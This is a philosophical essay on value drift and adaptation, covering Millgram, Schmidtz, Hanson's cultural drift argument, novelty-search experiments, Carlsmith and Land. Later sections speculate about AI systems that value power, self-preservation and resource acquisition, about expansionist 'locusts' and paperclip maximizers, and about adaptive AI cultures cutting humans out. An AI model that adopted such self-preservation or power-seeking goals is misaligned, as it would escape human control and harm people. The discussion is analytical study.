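But the instrumentalist can reply that if pleasure is evidence, it must be evidence of something, and perhaps that is the fixed goal. Millgram denies that any single thing makes everything worthwhile. He thinks G. E. Moore went wrong by asking what "good" is, as though everything worth pursuing shared one property, and that insisting on one answer to many questions is often the first mistake in philosophy. Carruthers' adaptive value might be such a single thing, but people don't seem to want it for its own sake. Someone who learns that she enjoys sugar because it helped her ancestors reproduce doesn't usually conclude that she should have more children. Her pleasures could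 indicate adaptive value even if it isn't her goal.

Millgram has a good case that people can acquire final goals which their earlier goals didn't call for, but a weaker case that they need to. Suppose an agent has one permanent final goal, to obtain whatever its pleasures are evidence of. It doesn't know in advance which activities will provide this. Each pleasant experience makes some answers more probable, as each mouthful of mushrooms did for Hanson's diner, and the agent changes its activities accordingly. It could refuse the pill for the same reason as the employee. It would also leave the laboratory or the dance company, and start its new work, when she would.

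Millgram could object that such a goal is too vague to act on. In the interview he rejects "do as you think the wise person would do" as a rule for society, because most people couldn't apply it on their own. A goal of doing well, whatever that turns out to mean, seems to have the same problem unless the agent has a signal of when it is doing well, and Millgram himself holds that people have one. Still, a goal this general may exclude so little that calling it fixed hardly means anything, which weakens the instrumentalist's reply.

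Pleasure can mislead both kinds of agent. Natural selection shaped our pleasures, like our goals, before there were banks or factories, so neither is sure to suit modern circumstances. Slot machines, for example, are pleasant enough to keep some people playing until they are ruined. In a niche where pleasure misleads, practical induction will produce bad ends, and an agent whose fixed goal depends on the same evidence will choose bad means. Experience can correct pleasure, since a gambler also feels the misery of losing his house, but correction takes time and he may lose the house first.

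How independent pleasure is from desire matters too. Chris Heathwood points out in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* that some theories explain pleasure in terms of desire and others don't. If enjoying an experience just is wanting it while it is happening, then Michelle's pleasure can't be an independent check on her desires. The pleasure could still surprise her, because she may not have wanted anything like it before she touched the tree. But she would be finding out what she now wants, and she would need a further argument to show that it is worth having.

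### Ends that consist in finding ends

In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) also wants to explain how someone can choose a final end rationally, but he uses only the means-end reasoning that instrumentalists already accept. He starts with the familiar final, instrumental and constitutive ends. A two-mile run is a constitutive end for someone who wants aerobic exercise, because running two miles is exercise and not merely a way to get it. Schmidtz then adds the maieutic end (from the Greek for midwifery), which one achieves by coming to have other ends.

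Schmidtz's example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She settles on surgery and goes to medical school. Her choice served an end she already had, settling on a career, but she may now pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz argues that the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for later pursuing it, so Kate need not pursue surgery in order to have a career just because she chose it for that reason. Similarly, he might have cultivated a love of writing because universities hire people who love to write, but he wouldn't necessarily stop wanting to write when he retired.

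This makes maieutic ends unlike the further ends that ordinary means serve. If Kate practised surgery only for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But once she has achieved her teenage goal of settling on a career, she no longer has to pursue it, and her reasons for operating remain. She would pursue that goal again only if she rejected surgery and longed for something new, though she may value having a career throughout. Schmidtz compares this to owning a car, which its owner values while it is safely parked but has to pursue only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill.

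Schmidtz places a general maieutic end, finding things to live for, above the particular ones. Choosing a career, a spouse or an ideal is a way of achieving it. Kate can also use it to compare possible careers, by asking how much each would give her to live for. She loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. She also wants work that other people depend on and that is hard enough to absorb her without overwhelming her. These criteria may not identify a single best career. Schmidtz thinks it can then be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it, since staying undecided has its own drawbacks.

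This is a middle position between instrumentalism and Millgram's view. Kate's final goals do change, since she comes to want successful operations for their own sake. But a lasting higher aim gives her reason to change them, so this isn't value drift. A lineage could go through any number of careers and still pass on the fixed aim of having things to live for.

Schmidtz offers three versions of the model, however, and only those that permanently keep a higher aim fit this middle position. In the simplest, the aim of finding things to live for is taken as given. In another, that aim is justified because people with something to live for are more likely to survive, and the aim of survival is taken as given. In the version he finds most complete, survival is justified in turn as a means to the careers and attachments that people acquire along the way. The justifications then form a circle, and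 no end has to stay fixed as the foundation. He compares the initial desire for survival to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. A lineage that followed this version could end up sharing no final goal with its founders, even though each step made sense to whoever took it.

He accepts that the general aim may persist, because one can always have more or less to live for. But he can also imagine someone whose life is so full that she should regretfully decline a new project, however worthwhile. Her aim would then be satisfied and require nothing more of her. She would still be adaptable as long as she would start looking again if her career collapsed.

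Schmidtz uses happiness to explain why the goals beneath the higher aim have to be final: people become happy by achieving things they care about independently, and without such care the achievement would give them nothing to be happy about. Something similar seems true of having things to live for. If Kate treated surgery only as a way to have something to live for, and cared about nothing in the operating theatre, she would probably not feel that her life had a purpose.

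This is the best argument so far that some adaptations require new final goals, but it depends on human psychology. Schmidtz thinks a bare desire to survive decays in people unless they find something to survive for. An agent whose commitment to its goal never weakened could treat every activity as a means forever without becoming listless. Schmidtz explains how creatures that need new ends for motivation come to have them, but doesn't show that a creature without that need would cope any worse.

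New final goals also make people slower to change again. Schmidtz uses Ulysses and the Sirens to show that people resist losing some desires more than others. If Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, he would shrug and plan to eat something else. Because he expects them to take away his desire to survive, he has himself tied to the mast. The more Kate's love of surgery resembles the desire to survive, the harder she will resist losing it. If their hands began to shake at fifty, a surgeon who only wanted an income could retrain at once, while Kate would have to grieve first. Schmidtz similarly warns that a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important, partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else, will have nothing if he tires of it.

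### A chemist becomes a factory manager

Millgram mentions people who started out as chemists and became factory floor organizers. Suppose Ilse has spent fifteen years developing dyes and cares about good chemistry for its own sake. Her firm closes the laboratory and offers her a job running the factory floor at the same salary.

On the fixed-goal account, Ilse still wants to do good chemistry and takes the job to get back to it, since the salary will pay for her own small laboratory in ten years. Meanwhile she learns to schedule shifts, plan maintenance and settle quarrels, and may do so very well, because a manager who does these things badly gets sacked. If her final goal had been more general, such as doing difficult work well, she wouldn't need the plan to return, since running the floor would serve that goal directly.

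In Millgram's example, a chemist who now runs a factory floor at first manages it as a chemist would. She pursues purity beyond what any customer has asked for, and is miserable. Then a pump fails one night, and she is elated when she reorganizes three crews and the orders leave on time. She feels much the same after sorting out the loading bay, but an improvement in purity gives her no pleasure. She concludes that what matters in this job is getting people's work to fit together, and she comes to want that for its own sake, although none of her goals in the laboratory required it.

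Schmidtz would start with the closure. Ilse has lost a large part of what she lived for, and settling on a career is again a goal she has to pursue. She considers teaching, a job with a competitor and the factory floor. The floor suits her talents, looks difficult enough to hold her attention and comes with sixty people who would depend on her. These reasons aren't quite decisive, but she can't wait, so she chooses the floor. Two years later she cares about it for its own sake, and no longer thinks of it as an answer to what to do with her life.

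Someone who watched her for those two years might not be able to tell which account was true, but offering her the old job at the same salary would help. If her final goal is still chemistry, she accepts at once. If she has come to care about the floor, she has a new reason to refuse, whether she acquired that goal by practical induction or while looking for something to live for. Telling these two apart would require knowing whether a lasting aim led her to look for a new goal or she simply discovered one while doing the job.

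It isn't obvious which Ilse is the best manager. Suppose they all need the same time to learn the work, but one who acquires a new final goal first spends an extra three months at half her normal output while she finds out what matters to her there. Her enthusiasm then makes her 5 per cent more productive than the Ilse who is saving up for a laboratory. She has lost an eighth of a year's output, so she needs two and a half years at the higher rate to make it up. If the factory closes before then, the Ilse with fixed goals has done better. Millgram argues from niches that appear and vanish quickly, but the faster they vanish, the less time an agent has to make up the output lost while learning to care about them.

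## The case that lineages adapt by letting their values vary

Ilse has to do all her adapting in a single career. A lineage has more ways to adapt, because its members can hold different values and selection can spread the ones that suit a changed world. Hanson thinks cultures got their values mostly this way, but he also thinks the process has broken down, so his view offers little support for value drift in general.

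### Foragers, farmers and adaptive successors

Hanson's main example is the move from foraging to farming. Foragers lived more or less as equals, while farmers came to accept hierarchy, war, religion, hard work and strict self-control. In *Forage vs Farm Future* Hanson says foragers' ways had been changing very slowly, but farming, helped by inventions such as religion, honour and politeness, pushed people rather quickly into behaviour that didn't come naturally to them. Industry then made people rich, and the pressure eased. According to *Staying Like Foragers*, people acted like farmers when farming required it, and now feel able to return to more natural ways. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson calls modern people hyper-farmers at work, where they put up with authority and obedience, and foragers at home, where they favour travel, art and democracy.

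Hanson takes this history to show that values follow circumstances. But an agent with fixed goals would also work hard while it had to and relax once it could afford to. On that reading, people wanted a forager's life all along, and practised the farmer's virtues for ten thousand years only because they had to. Hanson's reading requires that many farmers came to value piety or honour for its own sake. Wealth should help us tell the two readings apart, much as an offer of her old job would in Ilse's case, because a farmer who valued piety for its own sake would keep praying after he got rich. But the people who got rich were mostly the farmers' descendants, who may never have acquired the old values.

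Hanson thinks neither set of values is likely to suit the distant future, but that farming offers the better starting point because farmers managed to adapt at all. He would reuse their methods of getting people to do strange things and drop the details, such as love of land. For example, in a future of brain emulations (computer simulations of particular people's brains), religious emulations might more readily accept deletion when a more efficient version of them appeared. A commenter doubts this, because religious people are less accepting of death than the stereotype suggests. If Hanson is right, though, farmers should pass on their methods of instilling new values more than the values themselves.

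Lantz reports that Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Hanson for the podcast episode *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, says Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacities that made past civilizations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present order. Hanson's reason, given in *Our Big Oops*, is that maladaptive lineages disappear, so whatever people hope to achieve through distant descendants, they need those descendants to be adaptive.

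The gardeners could agree with all of this. They need successors who behave in ways that keep the lineage going, but those successors could still want gardens. The prediction is also nearly true by definition if "adaptive" only means "good at surviving", since the descendants who exist will be the ones whose lineages survived. A commenter on Hanson's post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complains that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several different things. A culture can be good at spreading itself or at helping its members have children. The commenter thinks modern capitalism does badly at the second, because birth rates in capitalist societies have fallen so far. So a set of values can spread while the families that hold it shrink, and a claim about adaptive lineages has to specify which kind of success is meant.

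Hanson's practical advice leaves more room for fixed goals than his predictions do. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he suggests choosing the few things one cares about most and packaging them with something adaptive. He imagines a foundation that scatters storage drives full of music around the planet for people to find after our civilization has declined. People who only listened to the music would gain no advantage over their neighbours. But if the drives came with a useful computer, people would keep the computer because it was useful, and the music would survive with it. Shulman's probes carry their instructions for creating happy lives in much the same way, as a small load on a machine that is good at spreading.

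### Drift without selection

Hanson pictures cultures as a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each way cultures can differ. Cultures inside an adaptive region of this space grow and split, while those outside it shrink and die. The region moves as the world changes, and the cultures also drift independently of it. The cultures keep up with the region if there are many of them, if those outside it die quickly, and if neither the region nor the cultures move too fast.

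In 1700, Hanson says, conditions favoured cultural adaptation. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people around a village. They tried to do things as their parents had, and the world around them took about a thousand years to change much. If a village adopted a harmful marriage custom, the next famine or war could destroy it, and its neighbours would absorb what was left. Since then, nation-states have merged the villages into a few hundred national cultures, and elites everywhere have come to resemble one another. Peace and wealth keep failing cultures alive. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, so Hanson reckons cultures have to adapt about fifty times as fast. Activists and youth movements also change values on purpose, but he thinks they seldom choose their causes by what would help a society last.

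A simple model from genetics shows how these quantities interact. Let *x* be some trait on which groups differ, such as how highly they value large families, and suppose that the best value of *x* moves by *k* each generation. The groups are spread around their average with variance *V*. A group at distance *d* from the best value grows in proportion to exp(−*d*²/2*W*), so a small *W* means harsh selection. In each generation, selection closes a fraction *V*/(*V* + *W*) of the gap between the average group and the best value, and then the best value moves on. If something keeps renewing the variation, the gap settles at

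*L* = *k*(*V* + *W*)/*V*.

With *V* = 4, *W* = 12 and *k* = 0.1, the average group trails the best value by 0.4. If the world changes fifty times as fast, the gap grows to 20. If the variance also falls to 1, the gap grows to 65, and if selection also becomes four times as weak, with *W* = 48, it reaches 245. These figures are invented, apart from Hanson's factor of fifty, but they illustrate why he worries more about the combination than about any one change. If *V* is zero, selection has no differences to act on and the groups never catch up. Even rapid changes in the groups' values add no variety if the groups all change together.

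Value drift therefore helps a lineage adapt only if its branches drift in different directions and the badly suited branches decline. A single world culture that drifts at random meets neither condition. After 100 random steps of equal size, it will typically be about ten steps from where it began, in a random direction. Hanson expects some of the movement to be worse than random, because people released from pressure slide back toward their "lazy, selfish, and myopic" default, as he calls it in *When Culture Stops Evolving* (Over the Mountains).

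But the formula works equally well if *x* is how deeply farmers plough. The model requires groups that behave differently, and differences in final goals are only one source of different behavior. A lineage that always wanted gardens could let each village choose its own crops and marriage customs, and it would adapt in the way the formula describes.

Hanson would answer that customs are harder to vary than crops. One farmer can try a new plough alone, but norms about marriage or parenting come with pressure to conform, so whole communities have to differ before selection can act on them. He compares these norms to the features that define a species, which evolve mainly by some species replacing others. He also compares them to firm-wide rules, such as rules about paperwork, which can't easily vary inside a firm and so improve only as firms with better rules beat firms with worse ones. He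 says that industries made up of many small firms innovate more overall. This is a good reason for a lineage to keep its communities separate, but it doesn't show that they need different final goals, unless sharing one makes them too alike in everything else.

Hanson suggests that the Amish and the Haredim, a strict Christian and a strict Jewish community, could come to dominate the future. Both have been doubling about every 20 years. At that rate, today's roughly 400,000 Amish would number about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Yet both groups work hard to keep their values from changing, and lose members who want to live more like their neighbours. Some of today's most successful lineages, judged by numbers of descendants, are therefore among the least willing to let their values drift. They may have been lucky in which values they froze. Hanson expects that if they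 came to dominate the world, they would grow rich, merge into a monoculture and start drifting too.

It is unclear how much cultural drift has already harmed the rest of the world. Hanson considers falling fertility the most plausible symptom. He also lists mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation, but each has other possible causes. The loss of cultural variety is also hard to measure. When the interviewer asked for a number, Hanson said it depends on how one weighs different kinds of difference, though he thinks even ten distinct cultures would be a huge drop from hundreds of thousands. A contributor to the forum thread *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* takes him to be arguing that a culture will get worse at achieving whatever it values. If that reading is right, even a culture with fixed final goals could decay, because its methods would accumulate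 errors that competition did not remove.

It can also make sense for values to change slowly. The economist Nathan Nunn argues that relying on tradition can be the best policy on average over time, even though it leaves people with traits that don't suit their surroundings after the world has changed. If so, the question for a lineage is how stable its values should be, and the best level could be less than complete stability.

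### Competition and the right amount of stability

An argument about competition between artificial agents reaches the same conclusion. Agents that care a great deal about preserving their values have to make sure their successors share them. Agents that are happy for any successor of theirs to gain power don't need to, so they can try untested designs, copy themselves freely and send the copies far away. Some of their offspring will turn against them, as colonies have turned against parent countries, but the parents may still have more influence on the future than if they had stayed home. But parents whose successors resemble them will have more descendants that resemble them, so competition should favour some intermediate degree of stability in values.

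Suppose a careful lineage checks every successor and grows by 5 per cent a year. A careless one grows by 7 per cent because it skips the checks, but each year 1 per cent of what still serves its original goal shifts to other goals. After a century the careful lineage has grown 131-fold. The careless one has grown 868-fold, and about 37 per cent of that still serves the original goal, which comes to 318 times the starting amount. The careless lineage therefore does better by its founders' own standards, as it will whenever the extra growth more than makes up for what is lost to other goals.

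This would make looser values more advantageous where there is new territory or a new field of ideas to exploit. In a settled world with a fixed supply of resources, the average lineage can only replace itself, so a lineage that checks its successors less has little extra growth to gain and still loses 1 per cent a year. At a frontier, whoever claims resources first can multiply. If the frontier is also unlike anything the lineage has met before, successors will be harder to check, because nobody knows how a new kind of mind will behave there. All of this is conjecture, with no data yet to support it.

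Most of the drifting lineage's advantage also depends on the resources the careful lineage spends on checking. If copying is free, as assumed, the careful lineage doesn't have to spend them. It would also grow by 7 per cent a year and be 868 times as large after a century, with everything still devoted to the original goal. This part of the argument therefore gives no reason to let values vary.

Another part of the case still holds. An agent may avoid experiences because it fears they will change it, as some religious people avoid learning things that might unsettle their faith. The agent then learns less, which makes it less adaptable. Free copying helps here too, since an agent could store its goal, learn whatever it could, and then restore the goal. But this works only if the agent can restore the old goal without losing what it learned.

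Societies provide a rougher comparison. Governments that tightly control what their subjects may say to one another are trying to preserve a set of values, and the most powerful countries today are not the ones that try hardest. But censorship also stops people from reporting that a bridge is unsafe or a harvest has failed. A society could allow open argument about means and still protect its ends, so we can't determine whether open argument about ends adds anything more by comparing how much countries censor.

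Agents with varied goals might still do better in new territory, because nobody knows which strategies work there and agents that want different things will try different things. A lineage with one goal might keep trying variations on a plan that can't succeed.

### Mazes and moving targets

Computer simulations of evolution provide some evidence that aiming straight at a goal can be a bad way to reach it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one set of runs, networks had more offspring the closer their robot finished to the goal. This rule is sensible in an easy maze, but in a deceptive one, robots that head for the goal get stuck in dead ends near it, and the route that works first leads away. A robot that has started along that route scores worse than one stuck beside the goal, so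 selection discards its network.

In another set of runs, the selection rule ignored the goal. It rewarded robots for finishing somewhere other robots hadn't. The program compared each robot's finishing point *x* with those of the rest of the population and an archive of earlier robots, found the *k* nearest, and scored the robot by its average distance from them:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

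where μᵢ is the *i*th nearest finishing point and *k* was 15. Once many robots had visited a dead end, going there earned almost nothing. The search had to move on to places that nobody had reached, and eventually one of these was the goal.

Lehman and Stanley gave each method 40 runs of up to 250,000 robots. In the easier of their two mazes, both methods always succeeded, but rewarding novelty took about 18,000 robots on average and rewarding closeness to the goal took about 56,000. In the harder, more deceptive maze, rewarding closeness succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and rewarding novelty in 39. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness was no better than random selection in that maze.

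Novelty search did well partly because the maze was enclosed. Robots had a limited number of new places to finish, and reaching most of them required learning to get round walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed the outer wall, robots could earn novelty indefinitely by driving off in different directions across empty space, and neither method solved the maze in more than a few runs in a hundred. They had also narrowed the search by using their knowledge of the robots' task to choose finishing position as the kind of novelty to reward. Rewarding new patterns of wheel movement instead might have produced varied movements but no robot that could solve the maze.

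Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, changed the target instead of removing it. They simulated the evolution of several kinds of system, including logic circuits, neural networks and models of RNA molecules. In some runs the goal was fixed, and in others it switched at regular intervals, often about every 20 generations, between tasks built from the same parts. For example, a circuit with two pairs of inputs might first have to report whether both pairs have exactly one input on, and later whether at least one pair does. Both tasks require checking whether each pair has exactly one input on, and they differ only in how the two results are combined.

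Speed was measured as the number of generations a population needed, starting from random genomes, to produce a perfect solution to a given goal. Populations with switching goals usually needed fewer generations, even though they spent many of them evolving toward a different goal. The harder the problem, the more switching helped. In the circuit simulations, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time a population needed under a fixed goal, so a problem that took ten times as long under a fixed goal had about five times as large a speed-up. A likely reason is that populations with one goal spend long periods stuck on designs that no small change improves. When the goal switches, small changes can often improve a stuck design for the new goal, and the changed design may be easier to improve for the first goal when it returns.

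Kashtan and colleagues found the largest speed-ups when each new goal shared subproblems with the last. Value drift is much less orderly. A culture that moves from valuing honour to valuing comfort may keep some of its skills, but nobody has chosen the second value so that pursuing it builds skills useful for the first.

### Varying goals on purpose

These experiments seem to refute a naive version of the fixed-goal strategy, in which an agent takes whatever step brings it visibly closer to its goal. But in every run, including those that rewarded only novelty, Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot that could reach the end of the maze. Kashtan and colleagues could likewise give a population a second task as practice for the first. In both cases the researchers kept the same purpose and varied the selection rule to serve it. A fixed-goal agent can do the same by rewarding curiosity, setting tasks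 that have no obvious use, or giving part of its wealth to groups with other aims, and then keeping whatever turns out to serve its own goal.

Commerce may already work like this. Hanson says in *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* that the parts of the world driven by capitalism, such as technology and trade, seem to have healthy cultural evolution. Investors in these areas mostly want a return on their money, and they fund a wide variety of firms to get it. Some founders care about rockets or bread for their own sake, and investors can profit from these passions without sharing them. The market doesn't require anyone to want profit, since firms that lose money close anyway. But the investors at least show that someone with one steady aim can benefit from other people's varied aims.

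To benefit, the agent has to recognize success. In the maze this was easy, because the program only had to check whether a robot had come close enough to the goal. Testing a new way of raising children might take a century, and by then the children's grandchildren will have made their own decisions. Hanson proposes choosing a measure of how well a group will be doing in a few centuries, letting people bet now on the result, and rewarding the group's leaders when the odds improve. He calls this a long shot. It needs competent government, and it could fail if the whole world shares the same harmful norms and ideas about status, which the people placing bets would presumably share too.

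When an agent judges the results of a varied search matters as much as how it judges them. If Lehman and Stanley had thrown away every robot that finished further from the goal than its parent, they would have turned novelty search back into the method that failed. The agent has to keep some results that look useless by its own standards, perhaps for a long time, without knowing in advance which are worth keeping. On average, the novelty search runs that solved the hard maze produced about 35,000 robots before one succeeded. Simulating a robot takes almost no resources. If each trial were a town with its own way of life, a lineage could run far fewer, and many of the failures would involve real misery. But selection among drifting lineages also needs failures, and those failures are lineages that die out. In *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson treats finding gentler methods as the central problem.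 He warns that unless something other than mass death and fragmentation can drive adaptation, civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely.

The agent also has to stop its searchers from taking over. Unlike a maze robot, a colony with its own aims can keep what it finds for itself. Suppose the gardeners keep 90 per cent of their wealth and give one per cent to each of ten colonies, which are free to want whatever they like. Everyone's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year until one colony discovers a way to grow by 7 per cent. If the gardeners copy the method after 20 years, they will stay about 62 times as rich as the colony. If they never copy it, the colony will overtake them in roughly 240 years. The gardeners therefore have plenty of time to copy the method, as long as they can see what the colony is doing and the method works for people who want gardens. If the colony hides the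 method, or uses its new wealth to keep others from adopting it, it will replace the gardeners who funded it.

Tighter control reduces the danger but makes the results less informative. If the gardeners forbade the colonies to trade with outsiders, they would learn little about which ways of life succeed among outsiders. Hanson faces this trade-off in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, where he hopes that capitalism will select adaptive cultures among future AI systems. He worries that people will prevent this by giving the systems too many protections or by passing laws that tie them to human culture. The commenter who objected to his use of "adaptive" asks why anyone would want such cultures to evolve freely, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

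## Final goals that rule out the winning strategy

One of the gardeners' colonies might discover that it would grow fastest by lying to its trading partners. The gardeners could understand exactly how this works and still refuse to do it if they value honesty for its own sake. How often an agent faces this conflict depends on what its final goals are about.

Suppose a lineage cares only about how many gardens exist in ten thousand years. It will choose whatever strategy leads to the most gardens. A lineage that also wants never to lie will reject some of the strategies that lead to more gardens. If its best honest strategy grows its wealth by 4 per cent a year, while a rival willing to lie can grow by 5 per cent, it will be 62 per cent poorer than the rival after a century.

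The exact form of the scruple also matters. An agent that wants everyone to tell as few lies as possible in total can tell one today to prevent a hundred tomorrow, but an agent that wants never to lie itself can't. An agent that merely dislikes lying, and would tell one lie for a thousand extra gardens, can keep up with unscrupulous rivals whenever the stakes are high enough.

### Carlsmith's list

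In 2025 Joe Carlsmith listed ways agents with good values might be unable to copy a rival's strategy. He set aside competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race in which all sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Better ways of making binding agreements would help there. His list includes cases where one side has an advantage because of its values, so the other side can't count on an agreement to remove it.

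Final goals can rule out lying, cheating and stealing, or strategies that do harm along the way. The most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. The success of liberal economies and democracies is limited reassurance because, as Carlsmith points out, that record covers about a century and few of the possible arrangements. An agent that objects to suffering without banning it absolutely might accept a brutal century in return for a billion good years. It would have no reason to accept the harm if the competition never ended, because the harm would never end either.

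Caring about frail biological humans could also be a handicap. Carlsmith distinguishes the workers, the values that direct the work, and the things those values are about. A parent can hire a security guard to protect her children even if neither she nor the children are strong. Human values could therefore stay competitive even if human workers didn't. But protecting the children still takes resources, which a rival without children could use to compete.

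How much this matters depends on how the cost of protection grows. Suppose a lineage starts with 100 units of wealth, earns 5 per cent a year and spends one unit a year on protecting people. Its wealth will eventually level off at 80 per cent of that of a rival that protects nobody. If it instead has to spend one per cent of its wealth every year, perhaps because its rivals' weapons improve as everyone gets richer, it will have 37 per cent as much as the rival after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries.

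All these cases concern adaptability, because a change in the world can make lying, cruelty or neglect newly advantageous, and an agent whose final goal rules them out can't adopt them. The rest of the list is less relevant, including the effort of preventing value drift, which effortless copying removes, and the advantage of values that others readily adopt. Carlsmith adds that careless agents may move faster than reflective ones, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. For example, a factory owner who never asks whether his machines can suffer spends no time on the question. That is a difference in how agents think, and a more reflective agent could do the same by postponing the question, unless its concern about suffering gave it a reason to ask now.

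Carlsmith worries most about locusts, which, like Shulman's Locusts, want to expand as fast as possible. He adds that they might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. They would then catch up with a rival that started ten light-years ahead after about a thousand light-years, instead of the ten trillion in Shulman's example. Since nothing can travel faster than light, they could gain that 1 per cent only if ordinary probes travel at less than about 99 per cent of the speed of light.

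The Eudaimonians would burn a galaxy only if they gained more than one in return. Locusts would burn it whatever they gained in return, because they want to consume resources. They also have no reason to agree to a slower race. A paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only to make paperclips, would agree to one because it wants resources left over to turn into paperclips.

If whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources, locusts will do much less damage. One reader thought this about 80 per cent likely, and estimated that ignoring locusts would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics, and is surprised by how confident people are about war in space.

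He also admits that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he is free to imagine whatever rival would do best, and it would be remarkable if no possible set of values had any advantage over one's own. Only some of the possible rivals ever arise in real competition, and locusts might not be among them. He doesn't think competitiveness is a single scale either, since whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land.

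### Minds devoted to their own growth

Even so, Carlsmith suspects that competition pushes agents toward valuing power for its own sake. The British philosopher Nick Land goes much further. He starts from the drives that Omohundro expects in almost any advanced AI, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. In a passage quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that everything nature has made creatures want for its own sake began as a means to something else and outgrew that purpose. He expects a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence to outcompete any mind held back by another purpose.

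Pollack thinks Land may be right about where values come from, since altruism and honour could be adaptations that helped our ancestors spread their genes. But he says that if nature has no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goals, and he chooses human ones. This is a reasonable answer to someone who says we ought to value intelligence above everything else, but it doesn't address the prediction that those who value it that way will win.

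*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends a version of that prediction. It accepts that a brilliant mind could want only paperclips, and that the winners might be indifferent to humans. But it argues that a mind that wanted only paperclips would have extra work to do while its rivals worked directly on becoming more capable. The mind would have to keep its idea of a paperclip clear as its understanding of physics changed, keep pursuing a goal it knew to be an accident of its training, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptive.

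The usual reply is that an agent with a long horizon can grow first and make paperclips later. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports this with a story in which aliens offer an intelligent agent a huge payment to achieve some goal. If the agent could work out how to achieve it for the money, an equally intelligent agent that wanted the goal for its own sake could do at least as well. By the same reasoning, a mind that wants paperclips in a billion years might improve itself just as well as one that wants improvement for its own sake. *Orthogonality Thesis* notes that the argument would fail if wanting paperclips required a mental defect, such as being unable to notice how pointless they are.

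The defender of Land's view answers that doing science "for now" isn't enough, because competition also tests whether a mind's motives survive long reflection and unexpected discoveries. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* names observations that would count against this prediction. One would be self-modifying systems that protected whatever goal they inherited without drifting toward a general interest in power. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals routinely beat agents that pursued intelligence.

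Keeping a final goal fixed might slow an agent's growth too little to matter. Suppose a mind must spend one hour a year keeping its idea of a paperclip up to date, and minds otherwise grow their wealth by 5 per cent a year. A rival that didn't need to do this would take about 120,000 years to become twice as rich as that mind. Over billions of years the rival would get far ahead, so growing first works best when growth will eventually end, as it does for Shulman's Eudaimonians when they run out of reachable galaxies. Endless growth also creates a problem for an agent that values a paperclip equally whenever it exists. The agent could always get more paperclips by waiting another year, so it might wait forever and make none.

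Another of Land's arguments depends more directly on whether goals can change. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thinks people who refuse such a pill will lose to people who take it. One reader objected that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent. If there were no safer way, and no way to restore his old values afterwards without losing what he had gained, then being willing to let his values drift would be an advantage. Land gives no good reason to think that all great improvements in intelligence are like this.

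A mind devoted to its own intelligence also has a final goal that rules out some strategies. A commenter on the selection argument points out that ants are enormously successful, and that a world where small agents could copy themselves using very few resources might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing ones. There, a paperclip maximizer could turn itself into a swarm of simple machines, as long as it expected the swarm to make paperclips eventually. To do the same, Land's mind would have to give up its intelligence, which is its final goal. The defender of Land's view replies that ants aren't competing with us for the universe, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but it doesn't show that more intelligence is always worth the resources it uses.

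### Patience and accurate beliefs

Economists have studied a more precise version of this problem by asking which traders will still be consuming anything after a very long period of trade. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) extend their own earlier results and those of Alvaro Sandroni (2000).

In their model, traders exchange a single good over an endless series of periods. In each period, chance decides the state of the world, such as whether it rains, with the same probabilities every time. Every trader receives some of the good in every period, and the total stays between fixed limits. Markets are complete, meaning traders can buy and sell claims to the good for every possible state at every future date.

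Traders differ in their payoff functions, discount factors and beliefs. A trader's payoff function gives the value it places on consuming a given amount now, and reflects its attitude to risk. Its discount factor β, between 0 and 1, means that it cares β times as much about the next period as about this one. Its beliefs about how likely the states are stay fixed, and give every state that can occur a probability above zero. Payoffs always rise with consumption, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

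Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

*s* = log β − Σ *p*(*x*) log[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)],

where *p*(*x*) is the true probability of state *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. They prove that any trader whose index is lower than someone else's will almost surely see its consumption shrink toward zero.

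The index doesn't include the payoff function. To see why, suppose two traders have the same beliefs but different discount factors. In equilibrium, the value the impatient trader puts on an extra unit keeps rising relative to the value the patient trader puts on it. Because the total supply is limited, this can go on forever only if the impatient trader's consumption falls toward zero. Attitudes to risk affect how fast that happens, but they can't prevent it.

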